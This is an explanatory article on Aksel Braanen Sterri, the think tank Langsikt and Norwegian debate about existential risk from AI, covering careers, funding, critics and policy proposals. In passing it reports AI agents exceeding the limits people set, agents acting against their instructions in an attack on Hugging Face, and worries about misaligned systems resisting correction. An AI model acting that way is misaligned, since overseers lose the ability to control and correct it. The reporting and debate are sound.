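# Aksel Braanen Sterri on existential risk from AI in Norwegian public debate

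## Who is Aksel Braanen Sterri, and how did he come to write about AI?

Aksel Braanen Sterri (born 1987) is a Norwegian philosopher who works on applied ethics and public policy. He was a columnist at the newspaper *Dagbladet* before and during his doctorate in philosophy, and in 2023 he joined Langsikt, a new Oslo think tank for long-term policy. He argues that politicians should take advanced AI seriously, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. With Peder Skjelbred, he has made a case for banning frontier AI research.

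An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would not qualify. Researchers who consider AI an existential risk usually start from alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A misaligned chatbot gives bad answers, but these researchers worry about a misaligned system that outperforms people at planning, persuasion and engineering, because such a system might also resist correction.

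Two moral ideas often accompany the concern. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. According to the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, some charities help a hundred or even a thousand times as many people as others with the same resources. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its defenders argue that future people count as much as people alive now, that there may be an enormous number of them, and that some choices made today will affect how they live or whether they live at all. On those premises, preventing extinction matters a great deal.

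The philosopher Alice Crary is hostile to both ideas. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) describes longtermism as an outgrowth of effective altruism, a movement founded by the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill that at first focused on poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms. A common objection to the longtermist turn is that once billions of possible future people are counted, their interests can outweigh almost any claim of people alive today.

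However, people can be concerned about AI without being longtermists. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. A writer's alarm about AI is therefore little evidence of his moral theory, and readers have to look for Sterri's in his earlier work.

### From party politics to practical ethics

Sterri first trained as a political scientist, taking a bachelor's and a master's degree at the University of Oslo. He wrote his master's thesis on the welfare state and happiness, and led the university's student council for a year during the degree. According to his 2022 *CV*, he then worked as a trainee and analyst in the Norwegian Labour Party (2012–2013), headed the think tank Progressiv in the same period, and spent two years as political adviser and editor at *Store norske leksikon*, the Norwegian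 encyclopedia. In 2014 he published a book on how Labour could again become the people's party.

He then worked full-time as a columnist and editorial writer at the newspaper *Dagbladet* from 2015 to 2017. He edited its opinion page in 2016 and wrote a monthly column there until 2021. His CV lists no other regular newspaper column and no post at *Aftenposten*, the Oslo daily where he and the AI researcher Inga Strümke published an article on AI in 2023.

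He wrote the monthly column while doing a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Oslo (2017–2021). Midway through the doctorate, he published a journal article in Norwegian whose title translates as "Provocative Public Philosophy". According to his University of Oxford staff profile, his thesis, *The ethics of delicate deals*, concerned our duties to the participants in delicate market transactions. His articles from these years include "Why States Should Buy Kidneys" and a paper on sex selection in India with the subtitle "Why a ban is not justified". In both titles he sides with permission, or even a state purchase, where many people's first instinct would be to forbid. His later support for a ban on frontier AI research therefore cannot have come from a general taste for prohibition.

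After his doctorate, he held a junior research fellowship at Linacre College, Oxford (2021–2022), and a postdoctoral post in Harvard's Department of Government (2022–2023). He held both during a longer appointment at OsloMet, a university in Oslo, where he led a three-year project on the ethics of contagion, funded by the Research Council of Norway.

### Emergencies as insurance

The paper from this period most relevant to catastrophe is about the duty to rescue. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine gave effective altruism much of its moral starting point, argued that someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning must wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He then argued that the same principle obliges people in rich countries to give money to strangers far away, because distance doesn't matter morally in itself. This duty is extremely demanding,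 because there is always another life that a donation could help to save, and the duty ends only when giving more would mean sacrificing something of comparable importance.

Most people accept a duty to save a child drowning in a pond but reject a duty to keep giving to people in need. Moen and Sterri discuss this difference in *The Ethics of Emergencies* (2021), for which Sterri won a Norwegian Fulbright prize for the best article by a young researcher. They explain that for Singer and Peter Unger, an emergency only makes vivid an extensive duty we always have. This theory is simple but appears to require us to give up the ordinary norms that treat emergencies as special. Frances Kamm, Jeremy Waldron and Larry Temkin keep those norms by treating emergencies as a real exception. Their theory is closer to common sense but more complicated, and the exception has proved hard to justify.

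Moen and Sterri propose the Informal-Insurance Model as a way to keep both the simple theory and the common-sense norms. Nobody knows in advance whether they will one day be the person in the water or the person on the bank. A norm that whoever is nearby must help burdens each of us little over a lifetime and enormously benefits the few who come to need it. An insurance company cannot pull anyone out of a pond, so the norm has to serve as the insurance. On this reasoning, emergencies are special, but the explanation appeals only to what makes people's lives go better, not to a separate moral principle for emergencies.

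The insurance view applies less well to chronic poverty, which is predictable, and a wealthy donor in Oslo does not face the same risk as the person who receives the money. A follower of Singer would object that if duties of rescue rest on shared risk, they seem to exclude the people with the least to offer in return. A defender of the insurance view could answer that it explains only the *extra* strength of emergency duties and leaves the general duty to help the poor unchanged. That would leave open how demanding the general duty is, which is where effective altruists most often disagree with other people.

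The paper lists "effective altruism" among its keywords and is Sterri's clearest engagement with the movement's philosophical roots. It aims to defend a part of ordinary morality that Singer's argument threatens, using methods that Singer's side would recognise. It is not a declaration of allegiance to the movement, and Sterri does not call himself an effective altruist or a longtermist in his CV.

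He extended the insurance idea to larger disasters. His unfinished papers in 2022 included "An Insurance Theory of Pandemic Obligations" and an article with F. D. Hjorthen on humanitarian intervention, opportunity costs and emergency norms. The analogy fits extinction less well, because insurance presupposes that someone survives to pay out. But the habit of asking what people should give up now to guard against a rare and very large loss still applies.

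### Teaching machine learning, and a talk about its emissions

He came to AI largely through teaching. In 2019 he taught technology ethics at Harvard College and received a certificate of distinction for it, and in 2021 and 2022 he co-led a course on data analysis and machine learning at the University of Oslo. In 2022 he gave a lecture at Oxford on "AI, Work, and Power" and published a blog post, "AI and the Transition Paradox". He was also planning a chapter on markets in data with the economist Glen Weyl and already working with Skjelbred, though on vaccine allocation.

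By September 2023 he was a postdoctoral researcher at OsloMet and "fagsjef" (head of substantive work) at the newly started Senter for langsiktig politikk, now known as Langsikt. He introduced himself this way in *Bærekraftig maskinlæring* (2023), the slides for a talk on sustainable machine learning at the research institute SINTEF, and listed various forms of risk from AI among the things he worked on.

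The talk itself was about energy and emissions. Sterri put AI's share of world electricity use at about 0.2 percent, and said that if the explosive growth in computing continued, AI would by 2030 need between 17 and 267 percent of the electricity the world was then using. He did not present this as a forecast. Growth might slow, he noted, or new hardware might suddenly raise efficiency. He then tested four principles for deciding when machine learning is ethically defensible:

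- **Climate neutrality:** machine learning is acceptable only if it adds no net emissions overall. Sterri objected that useful applications do not excuse the emissions of useless ones, and that a cure for cancer would surely be worth some emissions.
- **The UN's sustainable development goals:** machine learning is acceptable only if it promotes them. This gives no way to weigh one goal against another, and no credit for promoting a goal a lot instead of a little.
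- **Ranking by social benefit:** the state gives priority to the most valuable projects and stops the least valuable, as Norway's national transport plan does for roads and railways. Officials would struggle to judge the benefits, the procedure would delay innovation, and companies would spend money on influencing the result.
- **A carbon tax:** polluters pay, and the market sorts out which uses are worth the price.

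He settled on the carbon tax as the basis, with green subsidies and public funding on top. He acknowledged that willingness to pay gives the rich more influence than the poor, ignores animal welfare, and reflects how firms discount the future much more steeply than society should.

He argues here in a way typical of applied ethics that draws heavily on economics. He states a principle, finds the case it gets wrong, repairs the principle, and prefers a price to a permit where a price will do. But in his conclusion he made an exception for the most powerful AI models. He said there are independent reasons to control them, though he does not explain those reasons in the slides. The ranking approach might be useful for these models after all, he said, since it would let the state stop projects with a considerable risk of serious harm to society. Only months after the think tank started, he was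 treating the strongest models as a separate problem from ordinary pollution, one for which a tax might be the wrong instrument.

### Langsikt's people and money

Langsikt was founded as a company on 30 May 2023. The company-data page *SENTER FOR LANGSIKTIG POLITIKK AS* gives its registered purpose as developing and promoting ideas for a better and safer future for present and future generations. It is independent of political parties and pays no dividends. It launched publicly that August, according to the Oslo Chamber of Commerce's *International Forum and Christmas Dinner* (2023). Concern for future generations is a much weaker commitment than longtermism, and an environmental foundation could have the same stated purpose. Langsikt's documented ties to effective altruism are through its staff and funding.

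Eirik Mofoss, a co-founder of Langsikt, is the clearest link between the think tank and effective altruism. Langsikt's *Norwegian aid debate spring 2024* (2024) includes a translated interview from the weekly *Morgenbladet*, in which the journalist introduced him as a pioneer of effective altruism who had helped to found the charity Gi Effektivt and gave away 20 percent of his income. Mofoss had advised the Conservative Party's parliamentary group on fiscal policy, so the think tank's two best-documented figures come from opposite sides of Norwegian politics. He was still managing director when the Association of Nordic Engineers interviewed him for its *Can we still shape the future of AI?* (2026). Langsikt's chief of staff, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as eirine, is a former executive director of Effective Altruism Norway.

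Some of Langsikt's early money came from people whose main concern is AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists a recommended grant of $325,000 for the think tank's general support, to be received by Effektiv Altruisme Norge on its behalf. The funders in that round were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long financed work on AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. Many of the 30 grants were for AI safety groups, but the list also includes a project on feeding people after disasters. The procedure favours applicants that at least one adviser is enthusiastic about, so the grant does not show that the whole panel backed Langsikt. The fund also warned that some recommended grants might never be paid.

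Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, recommended the larger grant, $484,000 over two years, for Langsikt's work on Norwegian aid policy, not AI. The foundation changed its name in November 2025, as the EA Forum's *Coefficient Giving* records. These grants are large for an organisation whose revenue one commercial directory, Funnelfeedr's *SENTER FOR LANGSIKTIG POLITIKK AS*, puts at 5.8 million kroner, a little over half a million dollars. They show where support came from, but not that a funder chose the think tank's positions, and a general-support grant leaves that choice to the recipient.

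Eirik, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted the charity adviser Founders Pledge there to explain why an international movement might pay for policy work in a country of under six million people. Founders Pledge argued that small countries can have outsized influence as role models or exporters of policy, and that long-term reforms may be easier to carry out in them. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on larger countries copying the example.

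Norwegians had met this style of reasoning earlier, in a debate about aid. Mofoss complained in *Morgenbladet* that support for Ukraine came out of the aid budget, and so in practice from the world's poorest, and argued that Norway should put several billion kroner into a new malaria vaccine instead of less effective projects. The point was about opportunity cost, since money spent on one good thing cannot go to a better one. The development minister, Anne Beathe Tvinnereim, replied that the budget had grown enough to pay for Ukraine without moving money away from the poor, and that it was unworthy to set the two causes against each other.

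Sterri's own work at Langsikt also goes beyond AI. In 2025 several parties in the Norwegian parliament adopted parts of a consultation response on fish farming he co-wrote, according to *Media & Impact*, his co-author's web page. He was already working on related subjects in 2022, when he had papers under way on a tax on animal suffering and on the economic value of animal lives. Funnelfeedr's undated entry still lists his title as *fagsjef*.

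Longtermist ideas about AI also reached Norway independently of Langsikt. The centre-left think tank Agenda and the University of Oslo brought William MacAskill to Oslo for a public lecture, which Agenda released as a podcast, Agenda Magasin's *Agenda i Aulaen med William MacAskill*. MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is the best-known popular defence of longtermism, spoke about existential threats from AI and urged his audience to act now to save future generations from them.

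## Why does he think advanced AI should be taken seriously, and what do Norwegian critics say?

In April 2022, a year before Langsikt existed, Sterri published *AI and the Transition Paradox* on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre for practical ethics. The post is about wages and political power, and its argument has little in common with MacAskill's lecture in Oslo. It starts from a story that Sterri says prevails among both optimists and pessimists, in which AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most tasks "not too far in the future". This creates enormous wealth, but most people can't compete with AI, so they lose their income and the meaning, belonging and status that work gives them.

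Sterri writes that people can and should challenge this forecast, and refers them to *How AI Fails Us* by Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu, Glen Weyl and others. He does not defend the forecast or give it a probability or a date, but asks what would follow if it were true. His conclusion is therefore conditional, and a reader who expects AI to leave most jobs unaffected could accept the rest of his argument without being much alarmed.

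### An easy question and a hard one

Sterri asks what could replace work as a source of income and meaning, which he calls the easy question. For income, he takes up a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to tax profitable companies and property and pay everyone a basic income. Meaning is more difficult, since many people find welfare demeaning and unemployment is a major source of lasting unhappiness. Sterri answers that retired people already live on a kind of basic income and report being happier than people with jobs. He suggests that being without a job no longer marks them as failures, because nobody expects them to work and their friends don't work either. He finds this more plausible than the explanation that they are content because they have earned their leisure. He adds that the young are also happier than people of prime working age. This is weaker evidence than he suggests,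 because the young expect to work later and people in their forties have other worries besides their jobs.

The hard question is how countries would come to adopt a basic income. Sterri thinks it more plausible, if less comfortable, that ordinary people had to fight for the welfare state, often led by organised labour, than that it came with prosperity. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that countries spend more on education, health care and social insurance as they grow richer, because most rich countries are democracies and their voters want these things. If so, a basic income should arrive more or less when people need it. On Sterri's reading, workers won the welfare state because they could stop production by striking, because elites feared revolution (especially after 1917), and because full employment gave them bargaining power.

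On that reading, the spread of AI sets off a chain of effects:

1. AI replaces workers, and more people compete for the jobs that remain.
2. Wages fall and unions weaken.
3. Governments live largely on taxes on wages and consumption, so their revenue shrinks just as the need for a basic income grows.
4. Taxes on capital and property could fill the gap, but someone has to force them through, and the people with most reason to do so can no longer threaten to strike.

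The transition paradox is that as AI replaces more workers, it becomes harder to build the institutions they need. Sterri points out that governments did little to tax capital and land even when social democracy was at its strongest, and that they already struggle to tax the companies developing AI.

Sterri doubts that the unemployed would coordinate to vote for a basic income. They might instead lose faith in the system, or blame immigrants or foreign powers. His bleaker worry is that ordinary people could lose their rights. He thinks they gained a say in politics because the economy and the army needed them, and he asks how they will resist someone who tries to take their rights away if neither needs them anymore.

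Norway is an awkward case for this argument. The state taxes oil profits heavily and owns a very large investment fund, so it depends less on wage taxes than most states do. Sterri could answer that Norwegians built this system while their unions were strong, which is his point. But Norwegians now only have to defend a system that already exists, so the paradox is weaker in Norway than elsewhere.

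As a remedy, he wants AI developed by and for workers, so that it raises their productivity and their control over the means of production. He does not explain who would make the companies do this. Compelling them would take the political strength he expects workers to lose, so the proposal makes sense only if workers act early.

In the post, the danger comes from who owns the AI systems, not from systems that resist their owners, and Sterri does not mention extinction. A permanent loss of power for most of humanity might still count as an existential risk, since the term covers more than extinction. Sterri calls such a future dystopian but does not call it an existential risk.

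### From lost work to catastrophe

Sterri's only known statements in Norwegian about AI risk are the SINTEF talk of September 2023 and the *Aftenposten* article with Strümke from the same year, which was about a technology minister. The exception he made in the talk for the most powerful models goes beyond the concerns of the 2022 post, but he did not quantify the danger.

The change is clearer in *Automation and Its Discontents*, his article with Skjelbred, whose subtitle refers to safeguarding humanity. It proposes using anger over job losses to win a ban on advanced AI research, since catastrophic accidents "might not come in time" to do so. Mass unemployment, which he had treated in 2022 as the harm to avoid, is now also a means of preventing something worse. His emphasis had moved from work to catastrophe, though he still looked to organised labour for the political force. He need not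 have given up the first concern to take on the second.

### Does talk of doom distract from present harm?

The risk of human extinction from AI became news in Norway in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10 percent risk that AI would wipe out humanity over the next decade, as Resvoll (2026) reported in *Kan KI utslette oss?* ("Can AI wipe us out?"). Sterri and the Norwegian critics of such warnings are not known to have debated each other directly, so the critics' texts are part of the wider debate rather than replies to him.

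Mímir Kristjánsson, a member of parliament for the Red Party (Rødt), made the fullest case that focusing on doom is a distraction. In *Kappløpet mot apokalypsen* ("The race towards the apocalypse"), published in the left-wing daily *Klassekampen*, Kristjánsson (2026) argued that the intense focus on an AI doomsday can paralyse people. He argued that AI already does damage through hacking, revenge porn, the theft of artists' and writers' work, and the general decline of the internet. He wants politicians to begin with these harms, and in particular to limit how much of the world's electricity, water and land companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI may use for data centres.

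He also wrote, incorrectly, that Hubinger's 10 percent figure applied to the 2020s rather than to a full ten years. The error makes the warning more alarming, because a 10 percent risk is about 1 percent a year over ten years but about 3 percent a year over what was left of the 2020s.

Kristjánsson gives two explanations of why the companies carry on, and they are hard to reconcile. The first is that the developers sincerely fear what they are building but cannot stop, because they are racing each other and China, and because slowing down would burst an investment bubble. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of nearly 10,000 billion kroner in AI investment in 2026 alone. The second is that the warnings may be a marketing stunt to keep investors believing, but if the first explanation is right, they are not just advertising. The first is also close to Sterri's view in 2022, since neither man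 expects the people who profit from AI to restrain themselves.

Kristjánsson offers no evidence that fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. Alarm about catastrophe could instead build support for regulating the same companies. His own remedy would address both extinction risk and the other concerns if enough countries adopted it, because the largest models need the largest data centres. If Norway acted alone, developers could build them elsewhere.

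The objection does not describe Sterri well, judging by his SINTEF talk. He discussed machine learning's emissions and its use of electricity, water and scarce raw materials. He suggested that the authorities could require data centres to report their energy use, so that the state could tax the companies buying the computing power. He called for massive redistribution or, failing that, public funding to ensure that machine learning benefits everyone. He also described the most powerful models as the least green, so his worries about the environment and about advanced AI concerned the same systems.

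On data centres, Sterri and Kristjánsson disagree mainly about which policy to start with: Sterri would put a price on emissions, and Kristjánsson would limit resource use. Kristjánsson has a good point, at least for Norway. Nearly all Norwegian electricity is renewable, so a carbon tax would hardly affect a data centre there, however much power and land it took from other uses. A 2023 talk to technologists is evidence of one man's range of interests, but not of what newspapers and parliament spend their time on.

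An earlier article in *Aftenposten* made a similar demand without discussing extinction. According to Lund University, Nerland wanted AI policy to start from today's political issues, including economic inequality, border controls, police surveillance and energy use. In this view, society should decide what future it wants and then fit the technology to it. Someone worried about extinction could accept that order but would add that some futures would leave no chance to choose another.

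### Who gains from the warnings?

*Mener dommedagsprofetier gagner KI-selskapene* (Suvatne and Reisjå 2026), published by the broadcaster NRK on 17 September, covered the claim that prophecies of doom benefit the AI companies. Two days later, the NRK commentator Håvard Nyhus (2026) developed the claim in *Dommedag og andre gode forretningsmodellar* ("Doomsday and other good business models"). He compared the industry's leaders to a priesthood with private knowledge of the end times, and to people who set the world on fire and then sell fire protection. He wrote that no advertisement can compete with the claim that a tool is powerful enough to destroy the planet, and that people meanwhile spend less energy discussing copyright, electricity, mass surveillance and the concentration of power.

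But Nyhus asked readers to accept that the world faces a new existential threat, while taking the most urgent prophecies with a pinch of salt. That position is more defensible than the headline suggests. A company's motive for issuing a warning is a reason to check the warning, but does not show whether it is true. The motive also fits some speakers better than others. Coxon had left his job, and a philosopher who asks for a ban on frontier research is unlikely to be trying to sell it.

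*Klassekampen* returned to the question on 25 September in a podcast with the AI expert Ishita Barua, *Er dommedagstruslene om KI bare en distraksjon?* ("Are the doomsday threats about AI just a distraction?"). By then the idea that the companies profit from fear was well established in the Norwegian debate.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the ethics of technology at the University of Oslo, had criticised techno-optimism instead. The publications on his university page include two newspaper pieces from 2023, "A minister for technology optimists" in *Klassekampen*, written with Maja van der Velden, and "An AI billion for your techno-optimism" in *Morgenbladet*. One of his co-authors on the second was John Danaher, whose book on a world without work Sterri had cited approvingly the year before. In 2024 Sætra appeared on an episode of NRK's *Debatten* called "Is artificial intelligence the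 end?". He has also written a book on AI and the UN's sustainable development goals, which Sterri considered too crude a measure in his SINTEF talk. The two come closest to a common subject there, on sustainability rather than extinction.

### Doubts about the machines and the numbers

Some Norwegian sceptics object to the vocabulary. The writer Bjørn Stærk argued in *Aftenposten* in 2023 that AI is an old field with a misleading name and had, as a whole, been a disappointment. *Viktigheten av presisjon i KI-debatten* (2026), a post on a Nord University blog, quotes him and adds that calling spam filters, chatbots and imagined superintelligence "AI" hides how much their risks differ. Bjørnar Tessem, a professor in Bergen, complained in *Dagens Næringsliv* that serious researchers give these systems human qualities. In a passage quoted in the University of Bergen's *Bjørnar Tessem in Dagens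 Næringsliv*, he wrote that machines compute rather than think.

The call for precision is fair, and even Langsikt's 2023 submission on digitalisation put most uses of AI in the low-risk category. But Sterri's 2022 argument requires only that machines do the work better and more cheaply, not that they think. Stærk's verdict on whether they can do so looks weaker now. In July 2026 Strümke, Sterri's co-author in *Aftenposten*, said that AI agents were far better than most master's students, as Trong-Johansen (2026) reported in *Inga Strümke*. Her remark concerns ability, not extinction, but it supports the premise behind Sterri's worry about labour.

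Michael Riegler, a professor of AI at OsloMet, told Resvoll that he did not believe AI would wipe out humanity, and that Coxon's and Hubinger's predictions rested on weak data. He said estimates vary widely and often come from people without expertise in the areas AI is supposed to threaten. Specialists in those areas might not share the AI industry's scenarios. He still wanted people to take the risk seriously, but calmly. His criticisms give good reason to distrust a figure like 10 percent, but less reason to settle on one near zero, which would also need evidence.

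Ole-Christoffer Granmo, who heads an AI research centre at the University of Agder, argued that the danger comes from unreliability. The systems have become much more powerful in a short time but still do unexpected things, so the crucial choice is how many tasks people hand over to them. In his view, risk arises both when systems act on their own and when people trust them too much, even if the systems aren't hostile.

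### The case for concern

Kristian Wold, a lecturer at OsloMet and head of substantive work at the nonprofit Tryggere KI ("Safer AI"), would not rule out extinction. Asked how it might happen, he told Resvoll that predicting a superintelligence was like guessing how Magnus Carlsen would beat him at chess, since he would have to be as good as Carlsen to foresee the moves. He mentioned an engineered virus and swarms of small drones, but called both speculative. The comparison explains why a warning can be reasonable even if it is vague about method, but it assumes that the system would act against us. Wold bases that assumption on the possibility that autonomous systems will follow goals that conflict with ours, and on incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents went beyond the limits people had set.

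In November he turned to more measurable evidence. Wold (2026), in *Trygg KI*, reported that Anthropic had crossed, by its own account, a safety threshold it had set for how much AI speeds up its own development. A company's statement about its own power invites the suspicion Nyhus described, but Wold also cites the independent evaluator METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with large uncertainty, and that most of the acceleration now came from the company's use of its own AI.

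Wold explains the mechanism by describing a researcher's working day: having an idea, implementing it, running the experiment and judging the result. If AI can do all of this, progress no longer has to wait for people, and Wold fears that they could be sidelined. Faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes, though it does not by itself mean loss of control, and METR's estimate does not measure the probability of extinction. Wold also suggests that AI researchers may be starting to notice that they are replaceable themselves, which extends Sterri's earlier worry to the laboratories.

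Norwegian public bodies had taken up the subject before the alarm of 2026. In December 2025, the Norwegian Board of Technology and the Norwegian Human Rights Institution published *Superintelligence, power and human rights*. They explored versions of 2030 in which companies, states, global cooperation or a mixture of actors control a superintelligence, and asked what each would mean for human rights. In 2022, Sterri had raised a very similar question about who controls the technology.

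OsloMet's *An out-of-control race* describes a study of ordinary Norwegians by Dag Slettemeås, in which a majority saw AI as an existential threat and had little confidence that the authorities could regulate it. Respondents may have used "existential threat" to mean something broader than extinction. The combination of fear and low trust gives some support to Kristjánsson's worry about paralysis, but it could equally reflect how little regulation people had seen.

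Concern in parliament extended beyond the left. The Conservative Bård Ludvig Thorheim argued in *Norge bør ta initiativ til å stoppe ondsinnet KI* ("Norway should take the initiative to stop malicious AI", Digi.no, 2026) that AI might turn malicious, become conscious of its own interests, or get out of control. The case he cites, an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by agents acting against their instructions, is a precedent only for the last of these. He said that Norway, though small, could do a good deal about this global problem.

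## What do he and Langsikt want Norway to do about AI?

In 2023, Sterri and Inga Strümke published "Norge trenger en teknologiminister" ("Norway needs a technology minister") in the printed morning edition of *Aftenposten*. It is the only proposal on AI policy that he is known to have signed in a Norwegian newspaper. Strümke's publication list at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology gives only the year of the article.

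On 16 October 2023 the government announced a Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, with Karianne Tung as minister. Strümke then published her own piece in *Aftenposten*, "Norway has got a digitalisation minister. This time it could make a difference". The joint article's title suggests that it came before the announcement, but she and Sterri could have written it afterwards if they thought a digitalisation minister was not enough. Even if it came first, that would not show that it influenced the decision.

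Strümke also backed a different solution that year. In an article in the news outlet *Altinget* that Sterri did not sign, she and three co-authors wrote that AI required political leadership and that the prime minister should have the responsibility.

As head of the new ministry, Tung would be responsible for government personnel policy, the county governors' offices and the construction of new government buildings as well as technology, according to the Office of the Prime Minister's *Norway to establish new ministry* (2023). The ministry opened on 1 January 2024 with about 130 people from the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development, so the change mainly moved existing staff. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that technology and digitalisation required "knowledge, management and regulation", but the announcement did not mention AI.

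### Langsikt's 2023 submission

Langsikt presented a much fuller programme on 30 November 2023, in its response to the government's call for ideas for a new digitalisation strategy. The response, *Innspill til ny nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi* (Senter for langsiktig politikk, 2023), has no named authors, so its proposals are attributed here to Langsikt. Sterri was head of substantive work at the time, and an endnote cites his 2022 post on the transition paradox, but neither fact shows that he wrote the response.

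Langsikt started from a gap between what developers can build and what they understand. Developers know the training process well. A program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to make the model better at predicting its training data. But nobody decides what the individual numbers come to represent, so developers understand the finished model poorly. Langsikt wrote that recent progress had come mainly from more data and computing power, not from new knowledge of how the models work. The gap therefore widens as the models become more powerful.

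This makes it hard to predict what the next model will be able to do. Langsikt quoted Sam Altman, who had said that until OpenAI trained GPT-5, predicting its abilities was a fun guessing game. Langsikt added that people can discover new abilities in a model long after its release, and that developers have no robust way to ensure a model behaves as they want in new situations.

Langsikt used Google's illustration of its language model PaLM as evidence that larger models gain entirely new skills. Researchers dispute how sudden such gains are, because a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can make steady improvement look like a jump. Langsikt's argument doesn't depend on sudden jumps, however, because a developer who cannot explain why a model behaves well has little basis for promising that it will keep doing so as it improves.

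Langsikt then described three kinds of problem. Misuse means using AI to do harm, for instance through cyberattacks, biological weapons or surveillance. Accidents happen when systems don't behave as intended, and are most serious in critical infrastructure or weapons. Structural problems include discrimination, economic upheaval, loss of trust and destabilising races between states or companies. Langsikt expected all three to grow as systems became more powerful. It reported that many experts feared "very serious consequences for humanity" if systems became very capable before anyone could make them safe. The main text did not mention extinction, but one of that sentence's two endnotes cites the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI and extinction.

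Langsikt sorted its recommendations by task, but most of them match one or more of these problems:

| What Norway should do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Make the Digitalisation Agency an AI hub for the public sector | Too little expertise in the state |
| Widen the Data Protection Authority's mandate and expertise if it is to supervise algorithms | Harms other than loss of privacy |
| Register high-risk systems and AI accidents, and investigate the serious accidents | Accidents |
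| Strengthen cybersecurity as the National Security Authority had advised | Misuse |
| Appoint an official commission on AI and security | All three, including future scenarios |
| Expand a new cryptography centre to cover other sensitive technologies | Too little work on technical safeguards |
| Steer the government's "AI billion" for research towards interpretability and safety | Accidents with poorly understood models |
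| Ease researchers' access to health data, and consider a market for data | Missed benefits, and people's lack of control over their data |
| Fund a thorough legal review, clarify developers' liability, and consider making providers check their customers | Accidents and misuse |
| Appoint a global AI ambassador, create an AI unit in the Foreign Ministry, and settle a position on international AI safety before the UN summit in 2024 | Races between states and companies |

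The accident register follows most directly from the diagnosis. If developers can't predict how a model will fail, the state has to learn from failures after they happen. Langsikt suggested investigations modelled on those of Norway's accident investigation board. This approach has worked well in aviation, where investigators learn from each crash and airlines keep flying, but it would help much less with an accident too large to recover from.

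Liability has a similar limit. Langsikt wanted courts to be able to hold developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence. That suits systems whose inner workings even their makers can't explain. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to avoid a catastrophe that would cost far more.

Langsikt acknowledged that companies build the most powerful models outside Norway, and that a real safety policy for them needs international coordination. It listed ideas already being discussed, including a joint research centre like the particle physics laboratory CERN, an enforcement body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the monitoring and regulation of access to computing power. It wanted Norway to join these discussions, but did not endorse a particular institution or call for a ban or a pause.

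### What the government chose

In September 2024 the government published its digitalisation strategy to make Norway the world's most digitalised country by 2030. Earlier that month Støre (2024), in *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar*, said that 80 percent of the public sector should have adopted AI by the end of 2025. Such a target doesn't distinguish between a hospital that tests its systems carefully and one that doesn't. Langsikt had also wanted the state to use more AI, but most of its submission was about what could go wrong.

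The closest match to the proposed AI hub is KI Norge ("AI Norway"), a national body for the responsible use of AI that Tung launched while she was minister. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge*, she said it would help organisations that want to use AI but don't know whether they are allowed to or where to begin. KI Norge advises private companies as well as public agencies, so its scope is wider than that of Langsikt's hub, which was for the public sector. But advice on adoption does not replace a register of accidents or the power to investigate them.

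Langsikt had cited researchers who wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safe and ethical AI, but the government did not reserve research money for safety. UiB's *Nasjonal satsing på kunstig intelligens (KI-milliarden)* (2024), a University of Bergen presentation, lists three tracks for the AI billion: the effects of digital technology on society, research on the technologies themselves, and their use in business, government and science. Interpretability research would fit under the second track, but it would compete for money there with quantum technology, new sensors and digital security.

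Six Conservative members of parliament, including the former digitalisation ministers Nikolai Astrup and Linda Hofstad Helleland, proposed a similar legal review, though not in response to Langsikt. According to Stortinget's *Innst. 228 S (2023–2024)*, they wanted the government to find out which laws are unclear when applied to AI, with particular attention to transparency, legal safeguards, privacy and consumer rights. Langsikt also wanted to know who would pay for accidents.

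Langsikt had also warned that Norway could not rely on the EU's AI Act alone. Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its market law through the European Economic Area. In November 2023 the negotiators in Brussels had not yet agreed on the Act, and Langsikt feared that it would not cover the largest models. The final Act included duties for the developers of those models, which removed much of that concern. Langsikt also complained that the Act did not distinguish well enough between people who use AI systems and people the systems affect.

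Langsikt and the law firm EY wrote a voluntary standard, *Standard for tillitvekkende kunstig intelligens* (2024), to help Norwegian companies and public bodies identify and handle the risks of AI without waiting for new laws. Such a standard can make an employer or a municipality more careful about the systems it uses, but it has little effect on the foreign developers of the most powerful models.

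### Ten commandments, after the oil

Langsikt's best-known proposal is its Ten AI Commandments, which it commissioned from a 15-person expert group. The group modelled them on the Ten Oil Commandments of 1971, a parliamentary committee's principles for Norwegian oil policy. ANE describes the group without naming its members, and Sterri is not known to have been one of them.

Eirik Mofoss, Langsikt's managing director, told ANE that the commandments are meant to guide politicians over the long term, because detailed rules could be out of date almost as soon as parliament adopts them. The full version adds 44 specific recommendations. Most of the ten commandments are goals for making and using AI in Norway: secure infrastructure, better use of Norwegian data, reliable models trained on those data and available to everyone, leading research groups, competitive companies and better public services.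 The first is that the state should adapt welfare, taxes and ownership so that people share the benefits broadly. The last is that AI should give citizens a sense of purpose at work and in their free time.

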